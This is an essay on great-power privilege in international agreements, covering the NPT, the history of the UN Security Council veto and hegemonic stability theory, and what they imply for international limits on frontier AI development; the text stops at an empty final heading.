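# Great-power privilege in international agreements: the realist case and what it means for limits on AI

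## What great-power privilege means and why it is disputed

Great-power privilege is any formal advantage that an international agreement gives to its strongest members. Under the 1945 Charter of the United Nations, five states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) hold permanent seats on the Security Council, the UN body that can order sanctions and authorise force, and each can block its decisions. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the same five may keep nuclear arms, while every other party promises not to acquire them. Yet the Charter also contains the principle that all member states are legally equal. In *Great powers and outlaw states*, Simpson (2004) examines how one legal order can accommodate both this equality and great-power privilege, and traces the accommodation back to the start of the nineteenth century.

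Scholars disagree about whether an agreement needs this kind of privilege to work. One view is that an agreement works only if the strongest states join, and that they will join only on better terms than other states. The opposing view is that states without those terms eventually stop supporting rules that favour others, and that the agreement then gradually breaks down. Governments now have to decide whether to grant such privilege in agreements on artificial intelligence (AI).

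### Regimes and what makes them effective

Most of this argument concerns regimes, a broader term than treaties. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defined an international regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which states' expectations converge in one area of their relations. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger still used this definition when they surveyed the field more than twenty years after research on regimes began. The nuclear regime, for instance, includes the NPT, the inspectors who check on it, the conferences that review it and the general expectation that a new nuclear state is a problem for everybody.

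Krasner also required a regime to be more durable than a one-off bargain. States in a regime pass up some short-term gains because they expect others to do the same later, so the arrangement should survive at least some shifts in power and interest. Robert Jervis, who wrote for the same volume, did not consider the restraints that armies observed in Korea and other limited wars, such as not bombing the enemy's sanctuaries, to be regimes. Those restraints rested on short-term calculation, and the armies' conduct changed when power and interests changed.

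A great power here is a state strong enough that an agreement on a given subject fails, or loses most of its value, if that state stays out. Which states count therefore depends on the subject. In his work on economic regulation, the political scientist Daniel Drezner measures power by the size of a state's internal market, and a Carnegie Council review of his work notes that only the United States and the European Union qualified at the time. Russia did not qualify by that measure, though it is a great power for nuclear treaties.

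"Effective" is more ambiguous, because people use it to mean that states have joined a regime, that they comply with it, or that it changes the outcome. A state joins by formally accepting the rules, and it complies when it behaves as they require. A regime is effective only if the problem is smaller than it would have been without the regime. Iraq joined the NPT and ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, so joining did not bring compliance. The United States never ratified the 1996 treaty that bans nuclear tests, yet it set off no nuclear explosion for three decades after 1992, so its conduct matched a rule it had not fully accepted.

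The most misleading case is a state that joins an agreement and complies perfectly without changing its behavior, as when it signs a limit higher than anything it planned to build. Such an agreement lacks depth, which is the difference between what states do under it and what they would have done anyway. Depth is hard to observe because we can't see what states would have done otherwise. Counting members is easier, but full membership is weak evidence that an agreement works.

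### Exemption and control

One of the two forms of great-power privilege is exemption from limits or inspections that bind other states. The NPT is the standard example. It allows nuclear arms to states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967, which in practice means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties must open their nuclear material to international inspection. The five have no such duty under the treaty, though they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

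A control privilege gives a state more say in decisions, for example through a permanent seat or a heavier vote. The clearest example is the Security Council's veto. A resolution on any matter of substance needs nine of fifteen votes and fails if one permanent member votes against it. The Charter's ban on aggressive force applies to the permanent members too, but the Council enforces the ban, and a permanent member can veto a resolution against itself. Control over enforcement can therefore give a state much of the practical benefit of a formal exemption.

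Having a legal privilege is different from being able to break a rule without enforcement. A nuclear-armed party to the NPT breaks no rule by owning warheads, whereas Russia broke one when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning it, but the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion by a large majority within days. A veto can stop enforcement, but it doesn't make the conduct lawful, and other states can still call it a breach and act on that.

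Unequal treaty terms can favour weaker states. In the 1970s trade rules that Krasner discusses, rich countries granted poor ones preferences that departed from the basic norm of equal treatment. The rich countries saw these preferences as temporary and, at American insistence, included the idea that poorer countries would "graduate" to the ordinary rules as they developed. Speakers for the Third World read the same text as the beginning of a different order based on redistribution. The non-nuclear parties to the NPT have a similar dispute with the five recognised nuclear-weapon states over whether their exemption was meant to be permanent.

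Simpson uses the term "legalised hegemony" for an order in which minor powers recognise the superior status of a powerful elite as a political fact, and that recognition gives rise to constitutional privileges, rights and duties. States within the elite deal with each other as rough equals. If Simpson is right, even the strongest states hold their legal privileges partly because weaker ones accept them.

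### The two arguments

The case for privilege, usually called the realist case, runs as follows.

1. (Participation) A regime fails without the great powers.
2. (Price) Great powers join only if the regime privileges them.
3. (Conclusion) So an effective regime needs great-power privilege.

Drezner defends the participation claim in an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), writing that a concert of great powers is "a necessary and sufficient condition" for effective global governance on any transnational issue. In a later post for Cato Unbound (2007), he named global warming and pandemic prevention as problems for which no such concert existed. If a great power is defined as a state without which the agreement fails, however, the participation claim is true by definition and uninformative. The substantive question is which states, and how many, are in that position on a given subject.

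Drezner's claim also does not show that great powers will demand privileges in return for taking part. They could form a concert and then bind themselves by the same rules as everyone else. The case for privilege therefore needs a reason why strong states would refuse equal terms. The usual reason is that a strong state has a better outside option than a weak one, meaning that it can get more if it refuses the agreement. The leading state may also lose more under an equal limit, because it would be giving up its lead.

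Some realists add that states judge a bargain by relative gains, so they will refuse a deal that helps them but helps a rival more. This explains why a leading state wants a privilege and why every other state should hate to grant one. Where there are two great powers, each would like terms that favour it over the other. They cannot both get such terms, but they can both get an advantage over third parties, which may be why the familiar privileges go to a small group and treat its members alike.

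My main doubt would be about the conclusion, if the word "effective" in it is taken seriously.

The claims about participation and price show, at most, that privilege gets great powers to join. If the privilege is an exemption, they join without accepting any limits, and whether that matters depends on who causes the harm the agreement is meant to prevent. The NPT aims above all to stop nuclear weapons spreading to new states, so it can achieve much of its purpose while exempting the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. A pollution treaty that exempted the main polluters would be largely ineffective.

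The rival case has the same form.

1. (Consent) A regime lasts only while the states without privilege consent to it.
2. (Cost) Privilege costs their consent.
3. (Decay) So a regime built on privilege decays.

The consent of unprivileged states matters because they do most of the complying. They admit the inspectors, police their own exporters and pass the national laws that give the rules effect. The claim about the drawbacks of privilege depends on legitimacy, the belief among those under a rule that they ought to obey it, apart from force or reward. States that see the strong excused from a rule may follow it for a while out of fear or habit, but they lose their reason to make sacrifices for it.

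A regime can be said to decay when, as Krasner describes, its parts stop fitting together or practice drifts away from its rules. He contrasts spies who work under diplomatic cover with the seizure of American diplomats in Iran. The spies hide what they do, so the norm that protects envoys is weakened but survives. The Iranian government approved the seizure and so challenged the norm itself. An unequal regime could likewise decay through quiet evasion for years before any state openly rejects the rules.

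Both rival premises can be disputed. Great powers can sometimes get compliance without consent, by threatening to close their markets or by offering payment. The Carnegie Council's review notes that in Drezner's cases, not everyone follows the great powers willingly. It is also far from clear that inequality always reduces consent. A small state may dislike the NPT's double standard and still prefer it to having a nuclear-armed neighbour.

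The two cases could both be right, since one concerns how regimes start and the other how they last. It might be that no regime forms without privilege and that every privileged regime decays. The practical questions would then be how long the decay takes and whether the parties can reduce the privilege before it damages the regime.

### Who holds which view

"Realist" is a loose label for the case for privilege. Realism starts from the premise that states have no authority above them and must secure their own survival. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, infers that states fear one another and seek power relative to their rivals, and that the strongest states shape institutions to keep or enlarge their share of it. That fits the case for privilege, but Mearsheimer also concludes that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior". On his account,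 NATO was basically an American tool for managing power against the Soviet threat, and the balance of power, rather than NATO itself, kept the peace. Similarly, he cites the superpowers' arms control agreements as deals that roughly reflected the distribution of power.

If Mearsheimer is right, the case for privilege is much weaker, because there are hardly any effective regimes that privilege could make possible. His scepticism has a mixed record. Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin replied that he had expected the European Community to weaken after the Cold War and had thought NATO might disintegrate, when both were taking in new members.

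Realists also differ over what states want. Mearsheimer thinks they try to maximise their relative power, while those he calls defensive realists think they mainly try to preserve the existing balance. A defensive state might accept an equal limit that kept every state in its current position, and the claim about price would then be too strong. Krasner, himself a realist, took an intermediate position that he called "modified structural". He held that states are self-interested and power-seeking, but that regimes can still change their behaviour where uncoordinated self-interest leaves all of them worse off. He thought regimes could not matter where each state cares only about its margin over the others, and he cited Jervis on how few security regimes exist.

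The realist case relies on several writers who were not realists. Its main theoretical support is hegemonic stability theory, the claim that open and stable international orders arise and last when one state dominates. Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, credits the idea above all to Charles Kindleberger, a liberal economist who had helped plan the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe. In Kindleberger's account, the leading state carries more than its share of the burden, which is close to the opposite of an exemption. Robert Gilpin and Krasner, both realists, recast the leader as a state that pursues its own interest.

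Keohane, who named the theory, disagreed with it. In *After Hegemony*, he argued that states can cooperate without a dominant state and that regimes make this easier. Duncan Snidal, another critic, showed that the theory covers only a special case, because a small group of states can also find it worthwhile to bear the burden of cooperation. The smallest such group is called a K-group, and defenders of privilege now rely on this idea more than on single-state dominance.

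The practitioners do not divide neatly into realists and institutionalists either. According to John Ruggie, the American officials who built the United Nations had institutional aims as well as an eye to the balance of power, and "realist anti-institutionalists" opposed them at every turn. The veto, the favourite example in the realist case, therefore belongs to an organisation that many realists of the time distrusted.

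Ann Florini answered Drezner in a Cato Unbound essay with the example of international intellectual property protection. She argued that corporations put the subject on the agenda and that small states and civil society groups eventually determined what effective policy would be. Her example counts against the idea that a few great powers settle everything. It gives some support to the claim about consent but does not show that privilege destroys consent. Testing that requires looking at how unequal treaties have held up over time.

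### Why the question arises for AI

The companies that train the most capable AI systems are mostly American and Chinese. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found the development of advanced systems and chips concentrated in a handful of countries, and expected rivalry among major powers and leading companies to work against global regulation. Anyone who drafts an AI limit, meaning an international restriction on developing or deploying the most capable systems, such as a cap on the computing power used to train one, must decide whether it binds the United States and China. Exempting both might satisfy a government that mainly fears the spread of dangerous systems to more countries, but it does little for one that fears the most advanced systems whoever builds them. If the limit does bind the two, each has to stop at an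 agreed line and believe that the other has stopped too. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes them as locked in a contest for technological supremacy, doubts that rivals can trust mutual constraints on military capabilities, and observes that few existing governance efforts try to restrain frontier development at all. It attributes the deadlock to the main players' conflicting interests, so a privilege would help only if it changed what the two governments stand to gain. Any limit would also need help from middle powers, states that lack leading AI developers but have wealth, diplomatic weight or a place in the chip supply chain. If the United States and China were exempt, middle powers would have to decide whether to enforce on their own companies a rule that spares American and Chinese ones.

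## Hegemonic stability theory and what it says about privilege

The theory behind the claim that regimes fail without the great powers comes mostly from a debate about trade and money. In the 1970s Charles Kindleberger, Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner each looked back over the world economy since the nineteenth century and saw much the same pattern. Trade was fairly open and money fairly stable while Britain led, and again while the United States led after 1945. Between the wars, when neither country led, open trade and stable money both broke down. All three credited the open periods to the hegemon, or dominant state. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, explain that the three had different ideas of why a hegemon would take on this role. The difference matters here because a state that bears a burden for everyone else's benefit is not obviously privileged.

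### Kindleberger and the missing lender

In *The World in Depression* (1973), Kindleberger argued that the 1930s slump was so deep and long because no state was both able and willing to steady the world economy. In *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, Eichengreen and DeLong quote the passage where he lists three things such a state would have done: kept its market open to goods that found no buyers elsewhere, kept up long-term lending abroad during downturns, and supplied cash to banks in a panic. Britain had done this until 1913, but in 1929, he wrote, "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't."

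Kindleberger's main case is the banking crisis of 1931, which started in Vienna and spread to Berlin, London and New York. *The 1930s and the 1980s* (Kindleberger, 1988) revisits why nobody stopped it. The Bank for International Settlements, which had only just opened, tried to raise rescue loans for Austria but was too small. The Bank of England said Britain was too weak to lend more to central Europe. Kindleberger thought the United States and France did not yet recognize that they had responsibilities beyond their own borders.

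Looking ahead in 1973, Kindleberger, the theory's founder, preferred that states cede economic sovereignty to international institutions rather than rely on even so generous a hegemon, though he thought this perhaps the least likely of the good outcomes. Among the bad outcomes, he listed one in which the United States and Europe each kept a veto and neither pursued a positive programme.

### What Krasner's trade data fit

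While Kindleberger started from a crisis, Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, started from what states want, which he took to be income, growth, social stability and political power. A large, technically advanced state gains from open trade on almost every count. Its income rises, and so does its growth while its technological lead is widening. Imports disrupt its society less than its partners' societies because it trades a smaller share of its output. It also gains leverage, since a halt to trade would hurt its partners more. Small states want openness too, because they depend on trade and will be politically weak whatever they do. Medium-sized states are harder to predict, and the hegemon may have to win them over with access to its market or pressure them by withholding grants.

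To test this, Krasner measured openness by tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how much trade stayed within regional blocs. He measured power by income per head, the size of the economy, and shares of world trade and investment. The results for his six periods follow.

| Period | Leading state | Trade | Fit with the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Opening | Good |
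| 1880–1900 | Britain, past its peak | Modest closure | Good |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, declining further | Opening again | Partial |
| 1919–1939 | United States, strongest but passive | Closure | Partial |
| 1945–1960 | United States, dominant | Opening | Good |
| 1960 to mid-1970s | United States, in relative decline | Further opening | Partial |

The theory fits only three of the six cases well. The interwar years are the hardest to explain, because the United States was by then the world's strongest economy, yet it led the move toward closed trade by raising tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930. Krasner noted that the American share of world trade was only 26 percent larger than that of the next state, whereas Britain's had been about twice its nearest rival's in the late nineteenth century. Perhaps the United States was not yet big enough to open the system, but it barely tried, even though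 according to the theory it should have wanted to.

Krasner described the pattern as "out of phase". Britain stayed committed to free trade long after its position had slipped, and the United States took it up late. He explained the delays by domestic politics. Britain abolished the Corn Laws, its duties on imported grain, in 1846, which suited it as a rising industrial power. The change also strengthened exporters and the bankers of the City of London, who kept defending free trade when it no longer served the state so well. In the United States, a century of protection had built up interests that favoured tariffs, and Congress gave them easy access to tariff decisions, so policy changed only after a depression and a world war.

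This is plausible history, but it weakens the theory considerably. If policy can lag behind power by decades, almost any open period after a hegemon's decline can count as a delayed effect. Webb and Krasner admitted thirteen years later that nobody had systematically analyzed the lags.

By 1860 the American economy was already larger than the British one, and the United States kept its tariffs high for the rest of the century. The free-trade treaties of the 1860s spread across Europe anyway. Krasner read this as support for his view, since openness reached only as far as British influence did. The episode also shows that an order can work for a good while without the largest economy taking part, if the benefits don't depend on how that economy behaves.

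### Benevolent and coercive leaders

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated two strands in this literature. In the benevolent strand, the leader supplies something everyone enjoys and pays more than its share of the cost. In the coercive strand, the leader makes the others pay and writes the rules.

The benevolent strand rests on the idea of a public good, something that a state enjoys whether or not it helped to provide it. Kindleberger saw a stable world economy as such a good. A small state knows that its contribution will hardly affect whether the good exists, so it is tempted to free-ride, enjoying the benefit while leaving others to provide it. If every state is small, the good is undersupplied. A hegemon, however, gains enough from the good to justify providing it alone.

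Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) is the main text of the coercive strand. Gilpin held that dominant states build international institutions that reflect their own interests. He argued that power shifts away from the dominant state over time while the rules stay much the same, and that in the past a great war has usually resolved the mismatch. But he acknowledged that other states accept the leader's rule partly because it gives them security or prosperity, so the two strands overlap.

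Britain and the United States both combined coercion with concessions. Britain forced India into the international economy and intervened often in Latin America, but it also opened its own market to European grain. After 1945, the United States used its economic leverage to make Britain give up its system of trade preferences within the Empire. Yet it let weaker allies depart from free trade, tolerating the European Common Market and Japanese import restrictions to keep those allies on its side in the Cold War.

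Only the coercive strand leads directly to great-power privilege. A state that can make others contribute can also decide how much they contribute and give itself more voting power. A benevolent leader might ask for more say in return for contributing more, as a big shareholder would, but it would have to bargain for that, and we can't tell from the public-good argument whether it would succeed. Even a coercive leader's incentives are disputed. John Conybeare argued that hegemons may have the strongest reasons to exploit weaker nations, and Joanne Gowa replied that concern for their long-run reputation could hold hegemons back.

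Webb and Krasner instead distinguished the public-good argument from one about security. The security argument concerns relative gains, since a rival can turn extra wealth into military strength, but a hegemon is secure enough to let others catch up a little. This suggests that a leading state's generosity depends on how safe it feels, and one with a close rival feels much less safe than the United States did among its allies in 1950.

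### Small groups in place of a hegemon

Snidal's case for small groups starts with the public-good argument's assumption that states cannot act collectively. He thought this assumption would probably not hold. The illustrative numbers below show why that matters.

In a simple version of Kindleberger's world, a regime costs 100 to run and every state benefits whether or not it pays. One large state gains 130 and nine small ones gain 10 each. The large state pays the whole bill and still comes out 30 ahead, while the small ones pay nothing. If the large state were exempt from paying, there would be no regime, because the small states' combined gains of 90 would not cover the cost.

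A coercive leader in the same position would make the others pay. It could take nearly 10 from each before they preferred no regime, which would cut its own share of the cost to little more than 10. If it could also make an unrelated threat, such as closing its market to them, it could take more.

Now suppose there is no large state, and two middling states would each gain 60 from the regime. Neither will pay the full 100 alone, but if they split it, each pays 50 and comes out 10 ahead. Neither is tempted to free-ride, even though no state dominates, because the other would not sustain the regime alone.

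Three states that gain 45 each can also sustain the regime. Any two of them together gain only 90, so the regime needs all three, and an equal split costs each about 33. The K-group has one member in the first example, two in the second and three in the third.

If a fourth state also gains 45, the problem comes back. Any three of the four can sustain the regime, so each would prefer to be the one that stays out. A K-group is therefore most stable when it has no spare members, regardless of how powerful its members are relative to the rest of the world.

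Hegemony is then the case in which the K-group has a single member. Snidal also argued that a hegemon's decline can leave states collectively better off, with a fairer division of the gains, because others come to have enough at stake to contribute as the leader shrinks. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation can survive the decline but thought Snidal's defence of this claim was ill-founded. They supported it with a different model, so the conclusion does not depend on the details of Snidal's.

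The members of a K-group need enough resources between them, but they must also trust one another to contribute. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* makes this point about a group of great powers that, by its account, took over the American role from the mid-1970s. They had the resources to stabilize the world economy, but without an institution to make collaboration possible, they would have faced the usual problems of poor information and broken promises.

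The example has a further limitation that matters for arms control. Snidal observed that the theory covers only public goods, and the version with a single generous leader also requires a contribution that one state can make on behalf of the others. A large state can fund the inspectors or bail out a foreign bank, but it cannot refrain from building a weapon on another state's behalf. For a limit on weapons or AI, the K-group must include every state whose refusal would defeat the purpose, even those that gain little from the limit. Which states those are depends on who can build the weapon or AI system.

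### Regimes that outlive their hegemon

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane accepted that American dominance partly explains the economic order of the 1950s and 1960s, but not that the order had to end when that dominance did. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) write in *Choosing How to Cooperate* that Keohane saw the institutions themselves as the public good that the hegemon provides. Once the institutions exist, other states can use them to cooperate without the hegemon.

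His argument uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. If they expect to meet again and care enough about the future, the fear of losing later cooperation can keep both from cheating. Regimes help make this threat work by stating the rules plainly, so that everyone can recognise a breach. They also spare governments from negotiating from scratch each time. The GATT, the postwar trade agreement, had no enforcement powers of its own, but as Stone and colleagues note, it still helped countries to cooperate by making clear what they could expect of each other.

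If Keohane is right, a regime needs great powers mainly at its founding, and a privilege granted then may have no purpose later. His argument also suggests a drawback to exemption. States hold such a regime together by threatening to stop complying if another state cheats. An exempt state can't make this threat, because it has no compliance to withdraw. It would have to keep the others in line by payment, protection or punishment, which are the same tools a hegemon uses.

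Keohane's argument is weaker on how regimes begin. Building an institution itself takes collective effort, and he still relies on the hegemon to bear that burden, at least in the postwar case. The K-group explains this step better. Together, the two objections imply that a few states can start a regime without a hegemon and that it can keep going when their relative power changes.

### How later work judged the record

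By the mid-1970s all three founders of the theory were warning that American decline would bring closure and instability. Webb and Krasner checked the prediction at the end of the 1980s. The American share of the output of the rich market economies had fallen from 58 percent in 1953 to 40 percent in 1970, then stopped falling. Trade kept growing faster than output despite the end of fixed exchange rates in 1973, the oil shocks, and a spread of trade barriers other than tariffs. Between 1970 and 1987, exports and imports together rose from 11 to 22 percent of output in the United States and from 40 to 58 percent in West Germany, though they barely moved in Japan. If the United States was no longer a hegemon, the world economy had "remained too open" to fit the theory.

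One possible defence is that the United States was still a hegemon, though a weaker one. That may well be true, but then the test that the theory's founders set for it had not yet taken place. The theory also had no agreed threshold for when a state stops being a hegemon, and its founders had dated the American loss of that status anywhere from 1960 to the mid-1970s. Another defence, which Webb and Krasner credit to David Lake, is that two dominant states can sustain cooperation. This keeps the emphasis on power but gives up the claim about a single leader, and two dominant states are hard to distinguish from Snidal's small group.

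Stone and colleagues wrote more bluntly that the theory had been "rather thoroughly discredited", with little evidence to support it and mixed results in tests on trade. Power still matters in their own model, but in a different way. A leading state picks a group of partners and demands a level of effort from them, knowing that some will refuse if it asks too much. A very strong leader tends to build institutions and ends up with a narrow group that contributes a lot. A weaker leader gets a broader group that contributes less. So as the leader declines, participation generally rises but the agreement becomes shallower. Someone who judged a regime's success by its membership would therefore wrongly conclude that a stronger hegemon makes it less successful.

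The most ambitious recent test is more favourable to the theory. In *Hegemonic Globalization*, Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025) collected some 77,000 treaties signed between 1800 and 2020 and found that dominant states sign disproportionately many of them. They also found that treaty-making shifts towards rising powers, as when South America turned from Britain to the United States in the late nineteenth century. Countries that sign more treaties with each other also trade more, and treaties tend to increase before trade does. They argue that trade is easier between countries with similar policies, so when one country is large enough, the others move towards its preferred policy, which also makes it easier for them to trade with one another.

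This is good evidence that power shapes who signs treaties with whom, but much weaker evidence for the original theory. A count of treaties doesn't show how much they changed anyone's behaviour or whose interests their terms served. The two centuries of data also contain only two clear periods of single-state leadership, so however many treaties are counted, they can't rule out some other cause that both periods shared.

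In Broner and colleagues' model, the hegemon can threaten to stop trading with any country that does not adopt its policy. The threat benefits only a hegemon of middling size. A small one attracts too few followers to make up for the trade it loses, and a very large one doesn't need threats because other countries align with it anyway. So the strongest states, which should have the most privilege according to the coercive strand of the theory, may have the least use for pressure.

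### From supplying a regime to being exempt from it

Even if hegemonic stability theory is right that every regime needs a hegemon or a small group of states to supply it, this would support the realist claim that regimes need great powers to take part. It would not by itself show that great powers must receive privileges in return.

In the two-state version of the worked example, each state can pay anything from 40 to 60 without losing by the deal. The example doesn't determine how they divide the cost within that range, but both must pay something, because neither can profitably pay the full 100. With three states, each must pay at least 10. A member of a minimal K-group may get a discount, but it can't be exempt from the cost of a regime that needs its contribution.

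Being indispensable does not guarantee a state special terms either. The large state in the first example could threaten to contribute nothing unless the small ones gave it special terms. But if it carried out the threat, it would lose the 30 it gains from the regime, and if the small states know this, they have no reason to give way. The terms it can get depend on its outside option and on whether the others believe it would really refuse.

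A hegemon may also not need formal privilege. In Krasner's account, the leading state supports free trade because free trade suits it, and in the model of Broner and colleagues, everyone ends up near the hegemon's preferred policy. The same rule can then apply to everyone, and the hegemon's advantage is that the rule is the one it would have chosen.

It is less clear that this carries over from trade to limits on a technology. A leading exporter has good reason to open its own markets, but the leader in a dangerous technology may well prefer a rule that restrains everybody else, unless it fears the technology more than it values its lead. To conclude that the leader will get such an exemption, the realist has to add the premise about outside options, which is not part of hegemonic stability theory.

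## The Security Council veto as the price of great-power participation

Realists most often cite the Security Council veto to show that strong states join international agreements only on special terms. In this case, the strong states named their terms and might really have stayed out. Governments argued over the veto from late 1943 until June 1945, and several participants left accounts of what they wanted and why.

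### A League in which everyone had a veto

In the League of Nations, founded after the First World War, decisions needed the agreement of all members present, except on procedural questions and a few other matters. James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, counts up to 15 vetoes in the League's Council and 58 in its Assembly.

The United States never joined the League, although it would have had a permanent seat and a veto. The veto did not satisfy the Senate, which in 1919 wanted a way out of one of the obligations of membership. The League's founders had adopted the unanimity rule partly to head off opposition in the Senate, but senators disliked Article X, in which members undertook to protect one another's territory against aggression. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge argued that this would take away Congress's power to declare war. Thirty-five of the forty-nine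 Republican senators were willing to support the treaty if a statement made clear that Congress could require the United States to withdraw. President Woodrow Wilson refused this condition, and the treaty fell well short of the two-thirds it needed.

The veto did not keep other great powers in the League either. Japan blocked a resolution condemning its invasion of Manchuria and then left. Germany left in 1933. The League expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland, and Joseph Stalin later cited the expulsion when he insisted on a broad veto in the new organisation.

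### From Dumbarton Oaks to Yalta

American planners wanted fewer vetoes in the new body. In December 1943 Secretary of State Cordell Hull sent President Franklin Roosevelt a plan that required a simple majority on procedure and two-thirds on most other subjects. Decisions on disputes and the use of force would need either three-quarters of the votes or the agreement of all four permanent members, then the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China. A state involved in a dispute would not vote on it. The British and Chinese governments reportedly accepted this last condition, but the Soviet government rejected it.

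The disagreement dominated the talks at Dumbarton Oaks, the Washington estate where the four powers drafted proposals for the Charter in the autumn of 1944. According to James, the leaders of all four powers accepted a veto over nearly everything except a permanent member's own conduct. They disagreed on whether a member could also veto decisions about that, a question that drafters of AI treaties now face too. The American plan ruled out such a veto, while the Soviet plan allowed it. On 13 September the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, turned down a compromise, and the published proposals left the voting rule open.

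James explains the two positions by the votes each side could expect. The United States and Britain would have many friends in the Council, so they could safely go without a vote on their own disputes, while the Soviet Union would have almost none. But American leaders were not fully committed to their own plan. In January 1945 Roosevelt worried about what would happen if a quarrel with Mexico came before the Council and the United States could not vote.

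Roosevelt, Stalin and the British prime minister Winston Churchill settled the veto question at Yalta, in Crimea, in February 1945. *The basis of the veto power in the UN Security Council* (Pérez Gil, 2026) quotes the conference records, in which Stalin found it ridiculous that Albania should have an equal vote with the three powers that had won the war. Churchill came round to the Soviet view, though his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, did not. The Americans then proposed what became known as the Yalta formula, under which a party to a dispute would abstain while the Council tried to settle it peacefully, but would keep its vote, and its veto, once the Council turned to sanctions or force. The Soviet government accepted this on 7 February.

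### The smaller states at San Francisco

Delegates from about fifty states met in San Francisco on 25 April 1945 to finish the UN Charter. Many of the smaller states objected that the veto contradicted the sovereign equality that the great powers had proclaimed during the war. Herbert Evatt of Australia said "We don't mind a veto in a shooting-match," since the big powers would have to do the shooting, but he objected to a veto on discussion.

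Even the formula's scope was unclear. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable of 3 June to Australia's acting prime minister, Ben Chifley, reported that New Zealand had asked the four sponsoring governments to explain it. Only Britain replied, and its delegate offered just a personal opinion that the veto would not block an inquiry into a dispute. On 22 May the smaller states submitted 23 written questions. The American political scientist Francis Wilcox called this a "happy" decision because the questions exposed a disagreement among the great powers. On 1 June the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, announced that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute.

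The conference could have failed on this point. Harry Truman, president since Roosevelt's death in April, had already sent Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins to Moscow. Hopkins raised the point with Stalin on 6 June, and Stalin called it insignificant and gave way. Edward Stettinius, the US secretary of state, thought the conference would not have founded the United Nations if Stalin had backed Molotov.

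The four sponsors then answered the questionnaire in a joint statement. They said that no single member could stop the Council from discussing a dispute, but that the veto would apply from the investigation stage onward, because an investigation might start a chain of events that ended in enforcement. They argued that the permanent members could not be expected to take on such serious duties "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". They added that a vote on whether a question was procedural would itself be open to veto. A permanent member could therefore use one veto to stop a matter from being treated as procedural and a second to defeat the proposal, which diplomats call the double veto.

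Senator Tom Connally of the American delegation told the smaller states they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy of the draft.

In June 1945 the committee approved the voting rule by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba against and 15 abstentions. More than a third of the delegations that took part withheld their support, even though they had been told that the alternative was no organisation at all. *Majority Rule vs. Great Power Agreement in the United Nations* (1955) quotes the Mexican delegate's complaint that in this order "the mice could be stamped out" while the lions went unrestrained. Charles Malik of Lebanon wrote in his diary, "Power politics and bargaining nauseate me." Wilcox, writing in 1946, called the way the rule entered the Charter a "shot-gun wedding".

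The great powers also got a veto over matters far from war. On 25 May another committee had voted 30 to none that any seven of the Council's eleven members could nominate the Secretary-General, whether or not the permanent members agreed. On 14 June the committee on Council voting declared that decision void and applied the veto to the nomination. The rule still matters in choosing a Secretary-General. In November 2026, The Times of Israel's *Emirati UN chief candidate Nusseibeh said to draw just one objection* (2026) reported that two permanent members had again voted against the frontrunner, Rebeca Grynspan, in a poll of the Council.

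### How Article 27 works

The word "veto" does not appear in the Charter. The power comes from Article 27, and a proposal passes through it as follows.

1. If the proposal is procedural, such as adding an item to the agenda, any nine of the fifteen votes carry it and nobody has a veto. (Before the Council grew in 1965, the figure was seven of eleven.)
2. Any other proposal needs nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice an abstention or an absence counts as concurrence, so only a vote against is a veto.
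3. If the proposal falls under Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, a party to the dispute must abstain. The same applies to settlement through regional bodies under Article 52(3).
4. If it falls under Chapter VII, on sanctions and force, the duty to abstain does not apply, and a permanent member can veto measures against itself.

Not counting an abstention as a veto is a fairly loose reading of "concurring", but it has had large effects. In January 1950 the Soviet Union began boycotting the Council for not seating the People's Republic of China. The Council passed its resolutions on the Korean War that June and July while the Soviet seat was empty. The Soviet delegate returned in August and resumed using the veto.

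The veto gives each permanent member control over Chapter VII decisions, which in effect exempts it from enforcement. It can also use the veto to protect a friendly state, but the Charter does not require it to, so that state's protection depends on the permanent member's goodwill.

The duty to abstain under Chapter VI was meant to let the permanent members keep control without being exempt themselves, but it has largely lapsed. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the independent organisation Security Council Report, cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and one scholar's count of 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. Since 1960 compliance has been extremely rare. States disagree over what counts as a "dispute", and Council drafts often leave it unclear which chapter they fall under. When Russia vetoed a draft about its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council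 member invoked the rule. The report suggests that the other permanent members may have kept quiet because they feared losing their own votes in future disputes.

Each permanent member can also block changes to the veto itself. Under Article 108, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of all member states, including all five permanent members. States could enlarge the Council in 1965 because the change left the veto intact. Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in November 2026 that the UN needed reform, but as Infobae's *La cumbre entre Trump, Xi y Putin* (2026) points out, their declaration mentioned neither the Security Council nor the veto.

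### Was the price necessary?

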